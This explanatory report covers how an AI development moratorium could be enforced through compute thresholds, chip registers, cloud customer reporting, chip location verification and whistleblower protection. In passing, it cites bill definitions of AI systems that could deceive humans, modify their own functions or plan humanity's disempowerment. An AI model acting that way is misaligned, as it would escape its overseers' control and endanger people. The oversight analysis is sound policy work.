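# Enforcing a moratorium on AI development through compute monitoring and whistleblower protection

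## What a moratorium would forbid and how violations could be seen

A moratorium on AI development, often called a "pause", is a binding rule that stops companies and state bodies from developing AI models beyond a stated level. It may last for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Supporters fear that AI systems will become able to cause a catastrophe, or to act outside human control, before anyone knows how to make them safe. As of December 2026, no country appears to have a moratorium in force, but members of the US Congress have drafted bills. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow AI development.

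A moratorium is difficult to enforce because the forbidden development leaves few traces. Its product is a file that a developer can copy or hide, and a developer that continues in secret while its rivals stop could gain a great deal. A regulator, the national or international body that checks compliance, therefore cannot rely only on developers' own reports. It can also look for evidence in the chips used to develop AI and hear from the people who run them.

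### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the computing work that chips do and, by extension, the chips themselves. It is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The size of a model's training is the total number of operations used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI. The others are data, from which a model learns, and algorithms, the procedures that turn data into a working model.

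Most current AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips repeatedly pass data through the network and adjust the weights to improve the output. The number of operations depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the chips go through that data. Developers then usually refine the model with further training, for example by rewarding answers that human reviewers prefer. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example when chips compute the answer to a person's question, and it does not change the weights.

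A pause on development could leave existing services running, so a regulator would need to distinguish training from inference. The same chips can often do both, and inference, like training, can fill a data centre, because a developer may run many copies of a popular model at once. A regulator that knows only that a building holds 20,000 busy chips therefore cannot tell whether the operator is breaking the rule.

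The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which one of the American bills would impose a pause, while 10,000 H100s would take about a month. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually link them into a cluster inside one large data centre, where short connections reduce delays.

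### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can act on AI more effectively through compute than through data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. They base this argument on the importance of compute for the most capable models and on four properties of the hardware.

Large-scale training is hard to conceal because the chips sit in big data centres and draw a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues call this property detectability. They also describe compute as excludable, because a seller or a government can keep a physical chip from a particular user, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, so a regulator can count chips and operations and write a limit in those numbers. The supply chain is concentrated in a small number of companies that dominate chip design, fabrication and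 extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, and other firms cannot quickly replace them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, makes much the same case and adds some figures. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a verification system needs the cooperation of only a few firms. The compute used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which suggests that frontier developers cannot easily do without large clusters, at least while the trend lasts.

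Compute is detectable and quantifiable, which helps a regulator find a violation of a moratorium and show how large it was. Because compute is also excludable and its supply chain is concentrated, the regulator can cut off a violator's access to more chips. Sastry and colleagues describe several tools for detection and enforcement. To detect violations, regulators could require cloud companies and developers to report how much compute they use for training. An international registry could record who holds which AI chips, and monitoring software could check what the chips do without exposing the developer's data. To enforce the rules, manufacturers could limit how many chips a buyer can network together, or a risky training run could require the consent of several parties before it starts.

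Some of these proposals are closer to ready than others. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which is fair for the number and speed of the chips in a known building. It is harder to determine what those chips computed last month, and the paper acknowledges that some of its ideas still need fundamental research.

A limit on compute may also become less useful with time. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and better chips do the same work with fewer machines, so a forbidden project becomes smaller and harder to spot. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute; Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example. Controls also create a motive to divert chips or build a separate supply chain beyond the regulator's reach.

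Monitoring could also harm those who obey the rule by exposing personal data, leaking commercial and strategic secrets, or concentrating power in whoever controls the chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and adding legal safeguards to every control. The paper's nineteen co-authors, five of them from OpenAI, disagree considerably about which of the tools, if any, would be desirable.

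### Physical traces and the knowledge of insiders

Outsiders can check some facts about AI development, now or in the near future, such as how much compute a developer has, whether it is used for training or inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from and whether the developer followed agreed safety procedures. Inspecting a model directly to see whether it is too dangerous to build would be simpler, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this out of reach for now because researchers cannot reliably verify the inner workings of advanced models for other parties.

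The Board lists four ways to verify what a developer does:

- human-led audits, which require some access and trust
- software that keeps records of a computation in a form that is difficult to falsify
- hardware that attests to what the developer has done with it
- whistleblower protections, which let employees vouch credibly for their employers' claims, or contradict them

Most of the brief concerns compute. The Board calls one scheme promising, in which compute providers would act as gatekeepers. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider would check this notification before giving the developer access to a large cluster, and governments could add a licensing system. At first, the scheme would apply only to large training runs. It works better for monitoring developers who rent their chips than those who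 own them, since owners have no outside supplier to check them before each run.

Devices built into the chips, or added to them, could also cover owners. Tamper-detecting meters, for instance, could report how much energy each chip uses and how much data passes between chips, but the Board points out that they cannot verify what the chips are computing. More sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware. Experts disagree far more sharply about verification for agreements between states. Optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think the task is impossible. The Board also warns that developers could rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on chip locations or shipment tracing.

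Insiders would have to supply much of the remaining evidence. A whistleblower is an insider, such as an employee or contractor, who reports a violation or a danger. An engineer who set up a training run knows its purpose, which an energy meter cannot record. A technician may know of a site that its owner never reported to the regulator. Legal protection also requires no new chip, so a legislature could enact it while engineers were still working on the hardware. The Board includes only a single line on whistleblower protection and does not specify who would receive a report or how anyone would check it.

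An employee with inside knowledge may be mistaken, hold a grudge, see only a small part of a project, or be too frightened to speak. Physical evidence can make up for some of these weaknesses. If an insider reports a secret training run at a particular site, the regulator can compare the claim with records of chip deliveries and power use. An unexplained rise in power use is also more informative when someone who worked at the site can explain it.

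### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories want the option to pause or slow down later, in case the technology outpaces the people who build it, but the letter does not call for doing so now.

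The letter shows that many insiders take the danger seriously and will say so publicly, but it is weak evidence that they would report a violation. Signing a statement that one's chief executive has also signed carries little risk compared with accusing one's employer.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy either kind of system.

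The pause applies to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' longer section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so it could last for years if Congress were slow to fund the department or the department were slow to write its rules. Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive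 humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". These penalties also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the rules.

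Enforcing the pause and the ban would require different evidence. A regulator can estimate whether chips performed 10^25 operations from their number, their speed and the time they ran. But it cannot tell from outside whether a system matches human performance or could easily be modified to do so; someone has to test the model or describe what it did in the laboratory.

The one-page summary gives little detail on how the department would get this evidence. It provides for monitoring frontier AI systems "at all stages of the lifecycle for dangerous capabilities", and for supervising the removal of such capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It doesn't mention compute monitoring or whistleblowers, though the full text of the bill may deal with both. Employees who have worked on a forbidden project may know the most about it, but they could face prison themselves, and without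 some form of immunity the long sentence might keep them quiet.

A few employees of AI companies have openly backed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). The article also said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

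In March 2026, Sanders had already proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, which would stop the construction of new data centres rather than the training of models. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes a halt that would start immediately and last until Congress had passed laws against the harms of data centres, including higher utility costs and job losses. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to countries without similar protections. The conditions in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) would let local communities approve or reject new sites and have the Department of Energy collect and publish data on AI data centres.

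A ban on building data centres would be easier to enforce than a limit on training runs, because a construction site is much easier to see. It would slow the growth of compute, but developers could keep training larger models in their existing data centres. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after 25 March, when it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

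Critics' main objection is that a country that pauses alone loses ground to those that continue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill on these grounds, arguing that a ban would give up real benefits, such as faster medical research, and hand China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks (ITIF, 2026). Casar replied, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI and that no other industry sets its safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. The bill would also direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, and Sanders urged President Trump to work with President Xi Jinping of China on limits. These efforts answer the objection only if they lead to an agreement. Rival states would then have to check each other's compliance without much trust,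 which the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks would first require better protection of chips and software against tampering.

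## Writing a rule that can be checked

The wording of a ban determines what a regulator has to monitor. In 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. To check compliance, a regulator would have to measure how powerful a model is, ideally before the lab has finished training it. The American data centre bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes the letter but bans construction, which an inspector can check by looking at building sites.

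*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed proposals, contains the full text of a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing it afterward may be too late, because a dangerous model would already exist and someone could copy it. Their treaty therefore limits the number of operations used in training, which a regulator can estimate in advance.

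### Counting operations

Four numbers give the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

If 1,000 H100s each achieve 40% of their peak of about 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, they pass 10^22 FLOP in about 7 hours, 10^24 in about 29 days and 10^25 in about 290 days. Ten times as many chips would take a tenth of the time if they worked equally efficiently.

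An inspector can count the chips, look up their peak speed and use power records to estimate how long they ran. The share of peak speed that the chips reached is harder to learn from outside, because it depends on how well the developer's software keeps them supplied with data. A regulator can instead assume 100%, which gives the earliest time at which a site could have crossed the threshold. For 1,000 H100s and a threshold of 10^24 operations, that is after about 12 days.

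An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers behind the 10^15 figure, so using 8-bit numbers cuts the 12 days to about 6. The MIRI draft counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve its declared total by counting two 8-bit operations as one.

The formula gives the total operations performed by a set of chips, but the threshold applies to each model separately. A thousand H100s that ran for a month may have trained one forbidden model, thirty small permitted ones or none. To enforce a limit in FLOP, the regulator therefore has to find out how the operations were divided among jobs.

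### The thresholds in the main proposals

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set a numerical limit: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification and don't specify a number. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also sets a numerical limit, as does the rule proposed by the campaign group PauseAI (2024). PauseAI's rule would allow training beyond the level of GPT-4 only with a guarantee of safety.

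| Proposal | Ban or pause | Approval, licence or monitoring | Limit on computing speed | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | above 10^24 FLOP; above 10^23 for further training of an existing model | above 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 29 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 FLOP or more | company charter after the pause | – | 290 days |
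| PauseAI | above 10^25 FLOP, above 10^12 parameters, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's | above a set size, for example 10^9 parameters | – | 290 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | above 10^25 FLOP | – | – | 290 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^19 operations a second, licence above 10^17 | 79 years |
| Aguirre | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^20 operations a second, licence above 10^18 | 79 years |

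The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in about a year and a half. A ban at 10^27 would therefore leave today's leading developers some room to continue, while a ban at 10^25 would stop them immediately.

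By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits on warships so far below existing fleets that the signatories had to scrap dozens of ships.

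PauseAI's rule translates ability into numbers by counting a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it passes any one of three tests. The first is the number of parameters, which are essentially the model's weights, and an inspector can count them in the finished file. The second is a limit of 10^25 operations (FLOP) in training, which an inspector can check only with a record of those operations. The third requires a forecast of what the model will be able to do, which a developer can dispute. The tests are also not quite consistent with one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 itself, so the second test would catch models trained with about half of GPT-4's compute.

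### What the total has to include

A developer who faces a limit has a reason to move work outside what the rule covers, and modern training has several stages where that work could go. The first is pre-training, in which developers train a model on a very large general dataset. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

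The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. The definition explicitly includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good settings, if those searches update the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts before each update, and producing an attempt is inference. A rule that counted only the updates would miss much of the computation, so the drafters should state that the attempts count.

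Existing models need a separate limit because a developer could take a legally built model and train it further in a run that might look small on its own. The draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP. Regulators cannot recall the many such models whose weights are already public, but Scher and colleagues think regulators can prevent large modifications to them.

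The draft's count largely excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by another model), because generating text does not change any parameters. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^23 FLOP on generating data and another 9 × 10^23 on training with it. The project has used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the training run stays below the ban's threshold. Counting the generation would close this gap, but the regulator would have to trace where each dataset came from. Instead, for any run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft requires the developer to show inspectors all the training data and use only approved methods, including methods of generating data.

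Runs that build on one another raise a similar problem. A developer could perform twelve rounds of post-training of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, which would total more than 10^24 even though no round exceeds 10^23. The articles of the MIRI draft that set the limits do not specify whether such rounds add up. Inspectors would see each of these rounds, since each exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but they would not see a chain of rounds below that threshold. A tighter rule would keep a running total of the compute used to train a model and include it in the total for every model derived from it. To check that total, an inspector would need a record of which models each model was derived from, as well as a log of operations.

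Even a perfect count of training leaves out what happens afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing legal thresholds for training compute, such as those in the EU's AI Act, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. It also cites four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that can produce a leading model below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
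- reusing components of existing models
- expanding a model
- spending an unusually large amount of compute on inference

A running total could catch the first three, at least when the developer declares the original model. It would miss extra inference, because a model that computes for longer on each question can give better answers without further training. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds remain a useful first filter for capable models but do not govern what happens once training ends. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They write that if someone has already trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, controls must cover inference too and would be more invasive, which is one reason they want to stop development early.

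### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed about 1,000 in 2024. Models just below a fixed legal compute threshold therefore become more capable each year.

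More recent estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines estimates of each model's ability with its training compute and release date. It finds progress of about nine times a year, with estimates from 3 to 40, for models at the "frontier of algorithmic quality", which have the most efficient algorithms but not necessarily the greatest ability. Improvements in post-training may account for some of the difference between studies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these improvements add a further threefold gain each year. Multiplied by a threefold gain from pre-training, that also gives nine, though the agreement may be a coincidence because the two figures come from quite different methods.

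To keep forbidding the same level of ability, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by the rate of progress each year. The following figures start from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and show how many H100s could reach the new threshold in the same 290 days.

| Years after the start | Line at 3× a year | H100s needed | Line at 9× a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 1,000 | 10^25 | 1,000 |
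| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 333 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 111 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 111 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 37 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1 or 2 |

A forbidden project still needs a small server room after three years at the slower rate, but fits on a dozen chips after two years at the faster one. The choice of estimate matters more here than the choice between most of the proposed thresholds, and the evidence does not show which estimate is right.

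Algorithmic progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depended on scale. An earlier study had put total progress over a decade at a factor of 22,000, but for runs of about 10^16 FLOP the factor may have been only 20. This gives little reason to worry less about small secret projects, because 10^16 FLOP is a million times smaller than even the MIRI monitoring threshold, and a moratorium would cover much larger runs. The jumps are a more practical concern, because a schedule that lowers the compute threshold by a fixed factor every year could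 be too strict for several years and then, after one discovery, far too lax.

All these rates come from years of largely unrestricted development. Halting large runs might slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements show their value only at scale. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that AI systems that automate research could make algorithms improve even faster. The MIRI draft also bans some research to slow algorithmic progress directly.

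Somebody must therefore have the power to change the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could do so at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. This is quick for a treaty, but either country could restore the old limit after a month by using its veto.

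A lower threshold also has drawbacks. It brings more universities and small companies under the rule, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before other parts of enforcement do. Scher and colleagues warn that, if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

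### Other ways to word the ban

A regulator that cannot easily count the operations behind a model could instead cap the number of chips at any unsupervised site. The MIRI draft sets the cap at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Any larger group would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. An inspector would have to observe the number of chips at a site, their type and memory, and how they connect to chips elsewhere, but would not need to know what the chips compute.

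Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip cap to fit their FLOP limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency (8-bit numbers and half of peak speed), 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would take two years to reach 10^24. A small group could enter the monitored range without supervision, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. If algorithms became nine times as efficient, the same chips would need only about 81 days to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today, so this cap would have to fall too. The draft mentions 8 chips as a possible next step.

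The obvious way to evade a chip cap is to spread the work over many small sites. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second join them, or if they work together on a job over any network. An inspector can check the first two conditions on site, but detecting the third requires monitoring traffic between sites that may each appear to comply. The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* work on the same principle but allow much more computing power. Their outright bans start at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, respectively, running at full speed.

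A cap on the share of compute that a developer spends on AI research would slow development without stopping it. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, would set such a cap. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, it would limit the percentage of compute that such a company could use for this work, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet specify the limit.

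An inspector checking this rule would need two totals, one for all the company's computing and one for the part that serves research. The second requires a judgement about purpose, because the same model on the same chips may write code for a customer's website in the morning and for a new training method in the afternoon. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, also object that it lets each developer choose how to measure operations. A company could choose a method, and assign its chips to jobs, to make the research share look small. Independent verification of the reported figures would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

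A percentage cap also allows more research compute as the company grows. Under a cap of, say, 20%, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for research, and one with a million could use 200,000. The exemption for smaller models weakens the bill further, since companies might do their research with new models trained on less than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues want the exemption removed or revised. They think the whole bill, which also temporarily restricts the internal use of new models, might gain a year or so. They call that estimate quite optimistic.

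Requiring approval before each run lets a regulator prevent a violation. A large data centre can cross a threshold very fast. At 40% of peak throughput, 100,000 H100s pass 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes and 10^24 in about seven hours. An alarm triggered at the threshold would give inspectors no time to reach the site before the violation.

Under the MIRI draft, a developer that plans a training run above 10^22 FLOP must submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both sides must approve the run in writing. Once the run has begun, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. The inspectors have to read the code and data beforehand and then confirm that the chips run what they approved,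 which demands far more skill and access than counting chips. Companies would also have to show their most valuable secrets to foreign officials. To protect those secrets, the draft provides for logs of who has looked at the data and forbids inspectors to take away any storage device.

Approval also means somebody has to decide on exceptions. The draft allows them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the technical body considers safe, in some cases above 10^24 FLOP. These exceptions preserve useful work, but they require somebody to predict what a model will be able to do, which the FLOP limit was meant to avoid.

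A rule that chips must be switched off is the easiest to check, because an inspector has to confirm only that the declared chips are still there and draw no power. The MIRI draft requires a shutdown wherever other methods cannot give enough assurance that a site obeys the rules, with continual checks that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when every other check leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. But a shutdown would also end permitted uses of those chips, including services that people rely on. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to accept an agreement more readily if reliable monitoring lets such services continue.

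## Counting and locating the chips

To enforce the limits on training runs and clusters, the regulator needs to know where the chips are. It can keep a register of every AI chip, with its owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A regulator can track chips from the factory, but secret data centres may be hard to detect, and a search for large buildings could miss a training run spread over many small ones.

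Inspectors can keep track of chips by visiting data centres, counting what they find and installing cameras to make sure declared chips stay there. Alternatively, chips can report their own location. Inspections could start at once if owners let inspectors in. Location reporting probably needs chips that resist tampering better than today's.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A register starts with the manufacturers. The foundry that makes the chips reports how many working ones it delivered to each designer, and the designer, such as Nvidia, reports how many it received. If the figures differ, chips have left the supply chain before reaching their first owner. Outsiders have no such reports today, so the research group Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output by splitting the company's revenue among chip models and dividing each share by the model's reported price.

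Inspectors also need to identify each chip. A printed serial number is easy to read, but a smuggler can copy it onto another chip. Modern AI chips can store a secret key that lets an inspector verify a chip's identity cryptographically and check whether the label belongs to it.

A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a leasing company before anyone switches it on. If seller and buyer each report every handover, both have to lie to hide a diversion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls this record a chain of custody. Someone already seems to be using physical trackers to check where shipments go. Five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. The trackers were usually hidden in the packaging, but in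 one 2024 case they were inside the servers.

The final owner declares the address of each site and the serial numbers of the chips there. Inspectors can test a declaration by checking a random sample of the chips. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 100 are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 chips to have the same chance. The method fails if the owner has time to borrow chips from another site, so inspectors should arrive at short notice and count neighbouring sites on the same day.

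Retirement is the easiest stage to abuse, because an owner can report a working chip as scrapped and then move it. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of these chips at three to six years. If the total number of chips stayed constant, owners would retire between a sixth and a third of them every year, which would give them many chances to file false reports. A recycler or inspector should confirm each serial number before the regulator removes it from the register.

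### When the records disagree

The regulator can combine these records in a simple balance:

chips that should be present = chips at the start + chips bought − chips sold abroad − chips retired

The following invented example covers the first three years of a chip register in a country that began with no chips. For simplicity, every chip is an H100.

| Record | Chips |
|---|---|
| Makers and importers report sales into the country | 100,000 |
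| Owners report resale abroad, and foreign buyers confirm it | −6,000 |
| Owners report retirement | −12,000 |
| Chips that should be present | 82,000 |
| Chips that owners declare | 79,000 |
| Gap | 3,000 |

The regulator now looks up the serial numbers of the 3,000 missing chips. It finds 1,700 in a warehouse, waiting for a data centre to open, and 500 at the manufacturer for repair. The other 800 went to a reseller that has closed, and nobody has reported them since.

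The balance relied on owners' reports that 12,000 chips had been retired. Recyclers confirm only 11,000, so another 1,000 may still be running. The gap did not include these chips because the balance had already subtracted them as retired. In total, 1,800 chips are unaccounted for. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^24 operations in 16 days and 10^25 in a little over five months.

An error of 1.8% leaves enough chips unaccounted for to carry out a forbidden training run, though an auditor might accept an error of that size in a company's inventory. It doesn't prove that a run took place, since the reseller may have gone bankrupt and left the chips in a storeroom, and the recyclers may have lost some paperwork. But the regulator gains a list of serial numbers and last known owners, which it can use to question people or begin a search for a hidden site.

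### Customer records at cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so a register of owners does not show who is using them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. A provider would verify its customers' identities, record how much compute they use and report the largest users to the government. It could also cut off customers that broke the rules.

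Providers already have much of the necessary information because they bill customers for their use and collect basic technical data on how the hardware runs. Heim and colleagues think providers could use these data to estimate how much compute a customer has used and probably to recognise a large training run, though these methods are not yet robust against a customer who tries to evade them. Providers cannot currently verify finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, without access to the customer's code and data.

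Heim and colleagues consider customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A strict moratorium would also cover much cheaper workloads. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A customer could also divide its work among five providers under five company names and stay below the reporting threshold at each. To catch this, the regulator would need reports from all the providers and the names of the people who control each customer.

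American rules have so far concentrated on foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, began to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers. A moratorium that left them out would miss most American development.

A newer rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an overseas data centre needs an American licence if it supplies Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. By the formula in earlier US export rules, an H100 scores about 16,000 points, so the limit would be roughly 750 H100s. To apply the rule, a data centre has to know who its customers are and how much they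 use, and a moratorium regulator would want the same information. Nvidia reportedly now demands customer lists from neoclouds, the newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, before allocating them any chips.

These checks are weaker for a developer such as Meta, which computes mainly on its own chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal providers so that a company could not avoid them by labelling its work as internal, but the company would then be reporting on itself. This problem is smaller for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all of their compute. Those partners can see a great deal, but they also earn money from the developers they would have to report. Heim and colleagues also say the scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

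### Timing a signal to a chip

Between inspections, a chip could answer messages that show roughly where it is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, found timing schemes the most promising way to do this in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. The server measures the time between the two. Because no signal travels faster than light, this time sets a limit on the distance:

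distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × round-trip time

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in that city receives the chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending it a signal. The chip is then no more than 300 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the true distance is probably below 200 kilometres. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear nearer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Officials therefore "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

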